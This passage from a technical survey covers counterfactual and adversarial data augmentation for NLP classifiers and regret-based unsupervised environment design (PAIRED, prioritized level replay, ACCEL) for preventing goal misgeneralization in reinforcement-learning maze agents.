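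More edits of the kinds that workers happened to produce did not have the same effect. On that separate dataset, edited pairs beat an equal number of ordinary pairs only while the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. BERT scored 60.2% with the edits and 59.7% without, well within the variation between runs, while RoBERTa, the stronger pretrained model, scored 70.0% with them and 73.8% without. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, likewise found that edited data had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data. They concluded that paying for such edits as training data had no obvious value if an edit takes as long as writing a new example. The favourable results on product reviews and Twitter messages concern a different task, so both sets of results may be right.

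A possible remedy is to loosen the instruction to change as little as possible. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a program to generate larger and more varied edits of film reviews. In some settings, these edits improved sentiment classifiers more than edits by people did. However, larger edits are more likely to change an unrelated feature along with the label.

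### The distractor experiment

An earlier experiment on reading comprehension shows how counterexamples can teach a new proxy. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested systems that answer a question by selecting a few words from a Wikipedia paragraph. A program gave each paragraph a distractor, a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about which division of ABC handles domestic television distribution, the program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", then inserted a fake answer from a fixed list with one entry for each of 26 answer types, producing "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

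Workers corrected the grammar of these sentences and removed any that conflicted with the right answer. For each question, the program then kept the version that made the system's answer worst. Average scores for 16 systems dropped from 75.4 to 36.4 on a scale where 100 means the words match the right answer perfectly. People who saw one randomly chosen distractor scored 89.2, compared with 92.6 without it.

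Jia and Liang next retrained one of the systems from scratch on the original examples plus examples with distractors. Having workers correct a sentence for every training example would have cost too much, so they used the program's raw output. At first the retraining seemed to work. To check it, they built a second set of distractors that used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person, and put them at the start of the paragraph instead of the end.

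| Test paragraphs | Original training | Training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractor at the end, usual fake answers | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractor at the start, new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The gain shrank from 36 points to 5. Jia and Liang suggest that the system had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen most often. They changed the position and the answers together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The system presumably still used some last sentences, since some contain the right answer and its score without distractors hardly fell. It may have learned something narrower, such as avoiding answers in a last sentence that looks like the question.

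In these training examples, the position of the distractor never varied and its answers came from a short list. Both were themselves proxy features and needed the same balancing as the genre in the film reviews. Designers have to vary every feature of a counterexample that should not matter, such as position, wording and length.

### Questions written to fool a model

Another way to get variety is to let people look for failures. In adversarial data collection, workers see a model's answers while they write and try to make it fail, so they may find proxies that the designers never suspected. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) compared this with ordinary data collection in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or questions with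 no model involved. All workers wrote five questions about each passage for the same base pay, and those working against a model could double their pay by fooling it every time.

The researchers built three training sets of equal size from questions about the same passages. The first contained every question that had fooled BERT, about 11,300. The second was a random sample of all the questions written by workers trying to fool the model, whether or not they succeeded. The third was drawn from the questions of workers who had written ordinary ones. The researchers then trained several models on each set.

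Training on adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial questions. RoBERTa got 21.9% of the questions in an older adversarial test exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. But on nine of 12 other datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than after training on those that had fooled it. On biomedical questions, for example, it got 35.1% exactly right, compared with 23.5%.

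Training only on the questions that had fooled BERT lowered its accuracy further. On the Wikipedia questions that Jia and Liang had used, BERT answered 56.4% exactly after training on ordinary questions, 51.9% after training on the random selection of adversarial questions, and 42.6% after training on those that had fooled it. The likely reason is that keeping only these questions changed the mix of subjects. Of 1,130 ordinary questions set aside for validation, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of the 1,130 that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers had little reason to ask about them, which left too few such questions in the training set.

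These results are evidence against replacing ordinary data with the same amount of adversarial data, but weaker evidence against adding adversarial data to it. When the researchers combined the new questions with 23,100 existing ones, models trained with adversarial questions matched the others on more of the datasets. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues also suggest having workers edit existing questions until the model fails, which would keep the topics closer to the ordinary mix. People who red-team generative models are also tempted to repeat whatever works quickly.

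### Edits written by language models

Since 2025, researchers have mostly had language models write the edits, which removes much of the expense. Few studies have examined how the resulting data affect large language models. *COFFEQA* (2026), a study of question answering, notes that fine-tuning such models on counterfactual data has received little attention.

The most complete example still trains a small model. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) searched 550,000 training pairs for phrases that predict the label. "Nobody is" appeared 1,784 times, always in a pair labeled as a contradiction. For each suspect phrase, GPT-5 mini rewrote the premise to change the label but kept the hypothesis containing the phrase the same. Each edit needed unanimous approval from a panel of language models. In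 the resulting set, the link between the leading phrases and their labels fell from nearly 100% to 50%.

Román Jaimes fine-tuned a small version of ELECTRA on 14,631 original pairs, their edited versions and an equal number of ordinary pairs, randomly redrawn for each pass through the data. The model then got both the original and edited versions right for 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary data was 88.4%, one point below the starting model's. But the same pipeline wrote the training and test edits, and it targeted many of the same phrases in both. Jia and Liang's first retraining result looked just as convincing, so the 81.0% needs to be checked with edits made another way.

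The quality of the edits matters considerably. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares four ways of generating edits for a task where a model judges the opinion expressed about one aspect of a product or service. The best method, which validates its edits, raised robustness to counterfactual examples from 62.8% to 74.6% and ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4%. Prompting a language model without further steps raised robustness to 68.7%, and the other two methods slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. In *Macro* (2026), which used the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, one source of edits improved accuracy on two datasets, while a weaker source reduced it on both. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) describes some of the faults that checks have to catch, including edits that contradict the original text or make no sense beside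 it.

An edit may also change a proxy feature that the designers meant to hold fixed. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) raises this problem for reward models. *CoBA* (2025) departs further from the minimal edit by having a language model break each text into short factual statements and using those statements to counter several biases at once.

Designers can also apply the edits when the model is in use. Matton and colleagues have a second language model rewrite each input once for every value of the proxy feature, then average the classifier's answers. They tested this on six large language models and two classification benchmarks. The version they recommend often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data, without retraining.

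However, the average has to use the right weights. In the film example, the unfavourable review would get 83% as a romance and about 1% as a horror film. Equal weights give an average of 42%, but the content supports only 20%. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with equal weights still ranks the reviews correctly under their assumptions, which is enough for some purposes. The method also requires designers to know the proxy in advance, and the model still depends on that proxy as much as before.

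### Signs that one proxy has replaced another

The clearest sign that a system relies on a feature specific to its training counterexamples is a much higher score on counterexamples made by the same recipe than on those made by another, such as Jia and Liang's scores of 70.4 and 39.2. Designers can check for this by keeping whole types of edit out of training and by having different people or programs write the test set. Testing on random examples from the same batch will not reveal the problem, because they share whatever feature the system may have learned.

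A classifier that can recognize edited examples could learn one rule for them and keep the old proxy for all the others, so it is also worth testing for this ability. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained BERT to distinguish edited film reviews from original ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For natural language inference, it did about as well as always choosing the more common kind. The film review result shows only that a classifier could treat edited reviews differently, not that it would.

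Reliance on a second proxy may grow as reliance on the first declines. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which mainly concerns reward models, cites a study of image classifiers in which training against one known shortcut increased reliance on another that the designers had not labelled. Similarly, Joshi and He found that workers often created contradictions by adding words such as "not", which strengthened an existing link between negation and the contradiction label. On test examples that broke this link, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data. Designers would miss such a change if they measured only reliance on the proxy they had balanced.

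A persistent failure on one kind of example can also be a sign, even when that kind is common in training. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned on questions with counterfactual premises, which here means premises that contradict fact, not edited examples. The model quickly learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. It never did well on questions where the premise was irrelevant, even though these were as common in its training data as the other kinds.

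## Searching for counterexamples with an adversary that maximizes regret

People can write counterexamples by hand only if they can name the proxy, or at least know which parts of an example should change the answer. When nobody knows the proxy, a program can search for counterexamples by measuring lost reward. A mouse that ignores the cheese earns less reward than it could have, and the program can measure this even if nobody has noticed that the mouse is heading for the corner. The program only needs to give the highest scores to levels where the mouse misses cheese it could have reached.

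### Why the adversary should not minimize return

The simplest adversary looks for the levels where the agent gets the least reward. The table shows why this doesn't work, using the example of a mouse that always goes to the top-left corner and stays there. The results leave out the small discount that the mazes apply to longer routes.

| Maze | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
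| Unsolvable: walls cut off the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary: cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterexample: cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mouse earns nothing in both the unsolvable maze and the counterexample, so an adversary that minimizes return has no reason to prefer the counterexample. Regret, in the last column, is the best return achievable in a level minus the return that the current policy gets there:

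$$G_R(\pi,\ell) = \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi',\ell) - V_R(\pi,\ell).$$

Only the counterexample has positive regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined the minimum-return objective, which favors the policy with the highest return in its worst level, in theory and in their mazes. If the adversary can choose even one unsolvable maze, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so the corner-seeking policy is as good as any other under this objective. In the experiment, their search algorithms maximized the negative of the return. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes then made up around 80% of the adversary's stored levels for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from.

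The problem also occurs outside mazes. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated hopping robot while an adversary applied forces to its joints. Once the return-minimizing adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

Removing the unsolvable levels would help only partly. Suppose walls block all but one chest in one level of Keys and Chests, and the mouse opens that chest. In a second level, the mouse could open three chests but opens only two. An adversary that minimizes return would choose the first level, where the mouse has nothing left to learn. An adversary that maximizes regret would choose the second, because the regrets, again ignoring the discount, are 0 in the first level and 1 in the second.

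Dennis and colleagues match each way of choosing levels to a long-studied rule from decision theory. Training on a fixed mixture corresponds to Laplace's principle of treating all possibilities as equally likely, an adversary that minimizes return corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and one that maximizes regret corresponds to Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule. They also prove that when success and failure are clearly distinct and some policy succeeds in every solvable level, minimax regret selects such a policy. Suppose success earns between 0.9 and 1 and failure earns between 0 and 0.1. A policy that succeeds wherever possible never has a regret above 0.1, but one that fails in a solvable level has a regret of at least 0.8 there, so minimizing the largest regret rules it out.

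High regret can come from poor navigation as well as from a wrong goal. A mouse that looks for the cheese but gets lost also has a regret of 1. Early in training, when the mouse can barely navigate, nearly every solvable maze has high regret, so the search mainly gives it practice navigating. Counterexamples stand out only after the mouse can reliably solve ordinary mazes. Training on high-regret levels is useful in both cases, but designers still need to watch what the mouse does to know which failure they have found.

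### What a small worst-case regret guarantees

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns an objective called minimax expected regret. Let $\Lambda$ be any distribution over the available levels, and let $G_R(\pi,\Lambda)$ be the average regret of policy $\pi$ on it. The adversary chooses the distribution with the highest average regret, and training chooses the policy for which that maximum is lowest:

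$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\; G_R(\pi,\Lambda).$$

Like Theorem 1, which showed how fixed mixtures can fail, Theorem 2 assumes only that training ends within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Under that assumption, the policy's average true return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on every distribution over the available levels, whatever the share of counterexamples.

The proof is short. Because the agent observes which level it is in, a single policy can behave optimally in all of them. That policy has zero regret everywhere, so the optimum of the objective is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum therefore has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst distribution, and no more than that on any other, including the one it meets in deployment. The last step is to turn regret back into return. Since one policy can achieve the best return in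 every level at once, average regret equals the shortfall from the best average return:

$$\max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi',\text{deploy}) - V_R(\pi,\text{deploy}) = G_R(\pi,\text{deploy}) \le \varepsilon.$$

The proof doesn't use the proxy goal, so the bound covers every proxy, including those nobody has thought of. It also applies to each level separately, because the adversary can put all its weight on a single level. Fixed mixtures, by contrast, can leave an agent failing completely in some of the counterexamples. A regret-maximizing adversary would present only those levels, where the agent's regret is 1, far outside the tolerance.

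Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every distribution must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax expected regret optimum. This holds even if the policy was trained by another method.

The theorem doesn't show that training can reach a small $\varepsilon$. In Theorem 1, $\varepsilon$ measures a shortfall in average return, while in Theorem 2 it measures a shortfall in worst-case regret, which is probably much harder to reduce. A training run that gets within 0.02 of the best average may have a much larger shortfall on its worst level.

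### The assumptions behind the bound

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. If the level generator always puts the cheese in the corner, every policy that reaches the corner efficiently has zero regret, and no search over those levels will reveal that a policy is pursuing the corner instead of the cheese. The designers don't have to know which levels are counterexamples, but the generator has to be able to produce them, and the agent has to be able to train on them.

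The reward must also favour the true goal in those levels. If the mouse were wrongly rewarded for reaching the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, a mouse that went for the cheese would have high regret, and training would teach it to go to the corner instead.

The two remaining assumptions are that the adversary finds the worst distribution and that the agent can observe the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out what happens when each fails.

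For a weaker adversary, suppose that training ends with a policy and a level distribution that are nearly the best replies to each other. The policy's regret on that distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, which is zero. The distribution's regret is within $\delta$ of the highest that any distribution could produce for this policy. The policy's regret is then at most $\varepsilon$ on the adversary's distribution and at most

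$$\varepsilon + \delta$$

on any other. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the loss in deployment is at most 0.07. But if the adversary never comes across a maze with the cheese away from the corner, a corner-seeking mouse has no regret in any level it meets and a regret of 1 in the levels that the adversary missed. In that case $\delta$ is 1 and the bound is worthless. Designers can't normally calculate $\delta$, because that would require knowing the worst level.

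An agent that can't tell levels apart may have regret that training can't remove. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the end of the left arm in one and the right arm in the other. Reaching it earns 1, and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. If each maze comes up half the time, the agent's average return is 0 whatever it does. An agent that knew where the goal was would average 1, so regret stays at 1. The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the agent can see what it needs to and reaching the goal earns 0.9, so regret can't exceed 0.9. It therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing more to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

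Abdel Sadek and colleagues account for this by adding a term to the bound. Let $g$ be the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve, minus the lowest regret that any policy can achieve in deployment. The loss in deployment is then at most

$$\varepsilon + g.$$

If deployment consists of ordinary mazes, $g$ in this example is 1 − 0 = 1, which is more than the total reward available in those mazes. In the environments that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, $g$ is zero because the agent sees the whole grid. A robot with a camera would rarely see its whole environment.

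Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in stages. Training first minimizes the worst-case regret over all levels. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary used, removes those levels, and minimizes the worst-case regret over the rest. This repeats until no levels are left. The agent keeps the worst-case guarantee from the first stage, and at each later stage the worst regret in the remaining levels falls or stays the same. Their algorithm outperformed standard regret-based training where much of the regret was irreducible, although they describe it as a proof of concept.

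### PAIRED

No practical method computes the worst distribution exactly. In unsupervised environment design, a form of reinforcement learning, an adversary keeps choosing or building the training levels. The methods that use regret differ mainly in how they find levels and how they estimate the best return. Dennis and colleagues introduced one of the first of these methods, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED). It trains three neural networks together: the protagonist, which is the agent the designers want; the antagonist, which is a second agent; and an adversary that builds levels.

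In each round, the adversary builds a maze by placing the starting position, then the goal, then the obstacles one by one. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the maze several times. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. It then updates the protagonist to reduce this difference, and the antagonist and adversary to increase it.

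If the adversary builds an unsolvable maze, both agents score 0, and so does the adversary. To score well, it has to build mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. When quicker solutions earn more reward, the antagonist scores highest in easy mazes, so estimated regret is highest in the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

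In a human-designed labyrinth, agents trained against a regret-maximizing adversary reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary and 0% for agents trained on a fixed mixture of environments. The goal was the same in training and testing, so the experiment tested navigation.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof also requires the antagonist and the adversary together to be the best possible reply to the protagonist. Training several networks against one another doesn't always reach an equilibrium. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that, in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that merely happened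 to suit the antagonist.

Goal misgeneralization can also make the regret estimate wrong, because the antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist and may learn the same proxy. If both run to the corner, both earn 0 when the cheese is elsewhere, and the estimated regret is 0 even though the true regret is 1. The antagonist is rewarded for outperforming the protagonist, so it may eventually find the cheese, but until then the adversary gets no reward for building more counterexamples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test PAIRED in their mazes, but they suggest that future work could use a separate network to estimate the best return.

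### Prioritized level replay

Jiang and colleagues avoid training an adversary at all. Their method, robust prioritized level replay, generates levels at random and keeps the ones with the highest estimated regret in a fixed-size store called a buffer. The random generator and the buffer together play the part of the adversary. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Decide at random, with a fixed probability, whether to try new levels or replay stored ones.
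2. For new levels, generate them at random, let the agent play them without learning from them, and estimate its regret. Any level with a high enough estimate enters the buffer, replacing one with a lower estimate if the buffer is full.
3. For stored levels, draw them from the buffer, let the agent play them, update its policy, and revise the regret estimates.

The draw in the third step favours levels with high regret, but it also has to allow for estimates going out of date. A maze that defeated the mouse an hour ago may now be easy. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of replaying level $i$ as

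$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{h(S_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j h(S_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the level's estimated regret, and $h$ converts it into a weight, for instance according to its rank in the buffer. The current episode is number $c$, and $C_i$ is the episode in which the algorithm last estimated the level's regret, so the second term favours levels with old estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set both $\rho$ and $\beta$ to 0.1. The second term therefore contributes a tenth of the probability, and raising the weights to the tenth power directs most of the remaining replays to the levels at the top of the ranking.

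An earlier version of the algorithm also updated the policy on new levels. Jiang and colleagues removed these updates because they weaken the guarantee on worst-case regret. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction $p$ of training uses high-regret levels while the rest uses random ones, the worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the optimum by as much as $2(1-p)$. This bound is 0.1 when $p = 0.95$. When $p = 0.5$ it is 1, the largest possible regret, so it guarantees nothing. Training only on levels from the buffer reduces the bound to zero. The agent learns from fewer levels, but in their tests it generalized better.

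The guarantee still requires an equilibrium in which the buffer contains the levels with the highest regret, and random sampling has to find those levels first. When a level has many adjustable features, the useful combinations may be too rare for random sampling to find.

### ACCEL

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which creates new levels by editing those already in the buffer. ACCEL generates and replays levels as robust prioritized level replay does. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL also makes a few small random changes to a copy, such as adding or removing a wall. The agent plays the edited copy without learning from it, and the copy enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough.

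The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. If so, editing one high-regret level can produce many others that random sampling might take a very long time to find. In mazes, Parker-Holder and colleagues could start from empty rooms and let the edits add walls for as long as the resulting mazes remained challenging.

For goal misgeneralization, the assumption holds for some edits and fails for others. If the mouse ignores cheese in the middle of the maze, it will usually still ignore it after one wall is moved, so the edited maze is another counterexample. But a single edit that moves the cheese into the corner lowers the regret from 1 to 0, and the reverse edit turns an ordinary level into a counterexample.

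The method therefore depends heavily on what the edits can change, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared several kinds. Their main version applies 12 edits to each copy, which can add or remove walls or move the mouse's starting position but never move the cheese. Because the cheese stays in place, this version can produce more counterexamples from existing ones but can't create the first. In a second version, the last edit places the cheese again, with the same small chance of putting it away from the corner as in the original training mixture, so copies of a counterexample usually become ordinary levels. In a third version, the last edit moves the cheese to a random square, which can produce counterexamples even if the training mixture has none.

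The third version doesn't require designers to know that the mouse has learned to go to the corner, but they must make the cheese's position editable. An unknown proxy may depend on a feature they never thought to vary, in which case editing can't separate it from the true goal.

### Estimating the best return

Regret depends on the best return achievable in a level, which the algorithm usually doesn't know. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways of obtaining it. The max-latest estimator uses the highest return that the agent has ever achieved in that level:

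$$\hat G_{\text{max-latest}} = \text{highest return so far} - \text{current average return}.$$

The oracle estimator uses the best possible return in each maze, which a separate program calculates. When there is one piece of cheese, the program finds the length $d$ of the shortest path to it, and the best return is $\gamma^{d-1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.999. A path of 20 steps gives 0.981, and an unreachable piece of cheese gives 0. In Keys and Chests, the program checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. These calculations are possible only because the mazes are small and their rules are fully known. The oracle shows how well the search could work with perfect regret estimates, but designers of more complex systems would rarely have such an oracle.

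Max-latest works in any environment but has a serious weakness. Consider a new counterexample and a mouse that runs straight to the corner. Its highest return so far is 0 and its current average is 0, so the estimated regret is 0, exactly as in an unsolvable maze. The estimate rises only if the mouse reaches the cheese at least once by accident. Suppose it has a 5% chance of doing so in each episode and plays four episodes when the algorithm first tries the level. The chance of at least one success is

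$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19.$$

In about four cases out of five, the algorithm would rate the counterexample as worthless and discard it. If the mouse succeeds exactly once in four episodes, the estimate is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, high enough to keep the level. The estimator therefore favours counterexamples that the agent can solve by luck. The more consistently an agent pursues its proxy, the harder it is for max-latest to detect the error. Detection is also harder in tasks that require several correct steps, such as Keys and Chests, because lucky successes are rarer.

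Jiang and colleagues describe two related estimators. One, called MaxMC, also starts from the highest return so far, but subtracts the return the agent's critic predicts instead of the agent's average return. The other, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which the agent did better than its critic predicted. They warn that positive value loss is highly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy, which may be poor. If a mouse never goes near the cheese and its critic correctly predicts no reward, the mouse never does better than predicted, so the estimate is 0.

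### How a buffer amplifies rare counterexamples

A buffer can greatly increase the share of counterexamples. Suppose that 1% of randomly generated levels are counterexamples, the mouse has mastered ordinary mazes but ignores the cheese in the counterexamples, and the regret estimates are accurate. The algorithm generates 1,000 levels and keeps the 100 with the highest regret. About ten of the 1,000 are counterexamples, and all ten enter the buffer because they have the highest regret. They then make up 10% of the levels available for training, which is roughly the share that a fixed mixture needed in Cheese in the Corner.

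The share of counterexamples in the buffer can keep growing. If the mouse still ignores the cheese when the algorithm generates another 1,000 levels, ten more counterexamples replace ordinary levels and the share rises to 20%. After ten such batches, the buffer would contain only counterexamples. In practice, the mouse should start to learn before then, which lowers the regret of the mazes it has solved and lets mazes it still fails replace them. Because replays also favour the levels with the highest regret, counterexamples can make up a larger share of training than of the buffer.

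This gives a second reason not to train on new levels. If the agent learned from two new levels for every stored one, its training would contain only (10% + 1% + 1%) ÷ 3 = 4% counterexamples, not 10%.

Amplification needs at least one counterexample to start. If counterexamples make up 0.001% of generated levels, or one in 100,000, the first one takes an average of 100 batches of 1,000 levels to appear, and the chance that the first 100 batches contain none is 37%. Until one appears, the mouse trains only on ordinary levels. The first counterexample makes up 1% of the buffer when it arrives.

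The settings that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used allow a rough estimate of how many counterexamples a real training run would generate. In the two cheese environments, each agent trained for 200 million steps, or about 6,100 rounds with 256 mazes running in parallel. Robust prioritized level replay tried two batches of new levels for every round of training, which comes to about 3.1 million new levels if all 256 mazes in a batch were different. If one in 100,000 had the cheese away from the corner or the dish, there would be only about 31 such levels. The buffer held 4,096 levels, so even if all 31 stayed in it throughout, they would make up less than 1% of it. The extra play also roughly doubled the training time, from 40 to 80 minutes.

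ACCEL tried only one new batch per round, so it would encounter about 16 such levels, but it can edit them into many more. If every counterexample in the buffer produced one successful copy on each pass through the buffer, a single counterexample would become more than 4,000 after 12 passes. Real growth would be slower, because some edits block the path to the cheese and the agent learns as the copies accumulate. If the generator never produces a counterexample, only edits that can move the cheese could create the first one.

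## What regret-based search achieved in mazes, and where it failed

Regret-based search prevented goal misgeneralization in many, but not all, of the mazes where fixed-mixture training had failed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared fixed-mixture training with four regret-based procedures in Cheese in the Corner, Cheese on a Dish, and Keys and Chests. Each regret-based procedure combined a search method (robust prioritized level replay or ACCEL) with a regret estimator (max-latest or the oracle). They varied the share of counterexamples among the generated levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines.

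Every agent in the cheese mazes trained for 200 million steps, and every agent in Keys and Chests trained for 400 million. The researchers repeated the runs with several random seeds (eight in Cheese in the Corner) and gave every agent the 256-level test described earlier.

In Cheese in the Corner, all four regret-based procedures generalized correctly when 1% of the generated levels were counterexamples, about a tenth of the share that the fixed mixture needed. Some also did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle was the most robust. It generalized correctly at every positive share tested in all three environments, even 0.001%. Replay with max-latest was the least robust.

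When regret-based training failed, the agents showed the same signs of a wrong goal as those trained on fixed mixtures, including high proxy reward in counterexamples. Keys and Chests has no obvious proxy reward, so the researchers measured the average number of keys the mouse carried. The test levels had at most three chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys had probably collected too many.

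The researchers also tested one agent from each setup on all 122 cheese positions in the fixed maze. Agents trained with the more advanced methods reached the cheese in more positions, but some agents had blind spots, isolated squares where they missed it. A policy with a small worst-case regret would have no such squares, so these agents had not reached the minimax objective. Repeating this test during training would reveal blind spots early enough to correct them.

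### How the search changed the training mixture

The regret-based procedures worked mainly by raising the share of counterexamples in training. Every adversary chose counterexamples more often than the generator produced them, with one exception in Keys and Chests. The adversaries chose them less often as the generator produced fewer. All four procedures also quickly removed mazes with unreachable cheese from their buffers, whereas the adversary that minimized return had filled its buffer with them.

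Training for longer on a fixed mixture did not have the same effect. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended fixed-mixture training to 1,500 million steps, using three seeds. With 0.1% counterexamples, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. With smaller shares, they remained less robust than most regret-based agents were after 200 million steps.

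The regret-based procedures used roughly 600 million steps in total, including those on levels played only to estimate regret. The fixed-mixture agents played more than twice as many steps and still did worse.

Another experiment varied how easy the proxy was to learn. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of object. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, six identical grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese. The extra grids made the dish easier to learn as a proxy, despite its changing position. When a single grid marked the dish, all the procedures were fairly robust even with few counterexamples. Adding more dish grids made fixed-mixture training much more likely to fail, but hardly changed the regret-based results.

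The adversary's share of counterexamples also stayed about the same no matter how many grids marked the dish, which is expected because the search measures only lost reward.

Regret-based search was less reliable when the counterexamples were all alike. In one version of Cheese in the Corner, the generator placed the cheese only within a square region around the corner, and the researchers tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The regret-based procedures increased the share of near-corner counterexamples, but this prevented misgeneralization only in some cases. Agents trained on the fixed mixture did poorly whatever the size of the region.

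### When the generator produces no counterexamples

Replay can only repeat levels that the generator has already produced. When the generator produced no counterexamples, the agents trained only on ordinary mazes and learned the proxy goal. The main version of ACCEL also failed in this setting, because its edits never move the cheese and so could not create counterexamples.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested four versions of ACCEL to find out which edits help. Three of them appeared in the previous section. In the fourth, which can be called the mixed version, each of the 12 edits has a 1 in 12 chance of placing the cheese again according to the original training mixture. The chance that none of the 12 does so is

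$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{12}\right)^{12} \approx 0.35,$$

so about a third of the copies keep the cheese where it was.

The table applies these rules to Cheese in the Corner when 1% of generated levels are counterexamples. A counterexample here is any level with the cheese away from the corner, which is the definition the researchers used when counting them.

| Version of ACCEL | Chance that a copy of an ordinary level is a counterexample | Chance that a copy of a counterexample is still one | Result |
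|---|---|---|---|
| Main: cheese never moves | 0% | 100% | More robust than the next two |
| Mixed | 0.6% | 36% | Between the versions above and below |
| Last edit places the cheese as in the training mixture | 1% | 1% | Less robust than the main version |
| Last edit moves the cheese to a random square | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Fills the buffer with counterexamples even at a share of zero |

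In the first three rows, the versions that preserved counterexamples more reliably performed better, even though they were worse at creating them. Once the generator supplies a few counterexamples, reliably copying them helps much more than making edits that create a new one 1% of the time.

When the share is zero, there is nothing to copy, so only the last version can help. It filled the buffer with counterexamples under both regret estimators. The researchers treat it as a baseline because its edits don't depend on the training mixture.

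Designers who know the proxy can detect this failure by counting counterexamples among the new levels and the edited copies. If both counts stay at zero, a better regret estimator will not help. Designers who don't know the proxy can record how each feature of the levels varies and look for features that never change or always occur together. In Cheese in the Corner, a map of cheese positions would show every piece in the same square. This check can't reveal a feature that nobody recorded.

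### Misleading regret estimates in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with max-latest did worse than fixed-mixture training. Max-latest depends on the agent's lucky successes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that these are unlikely in counterexamples, where chests are scarce.

This can reverse the ranking of two levels, as in the invented example below. Each chest is worth 1, and the mouse plays each level four times.

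| Level | Best possible return | Mouse's returns | True regret | Max-latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterexample | 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

The mouse has more to learn from the counterexample, but the ordinary level gets the higher estimate because the mouse's results vary there.

These errors hurt ACCEL more than they hurt replay, probably because ACCEL also makes edited copies of the levels it trains on. If the estimator overrates an ordinary level, it is likely to overrate the copies too, and they can fill the buffer. The mixed version of ACCEL did just as badly with max-latest.

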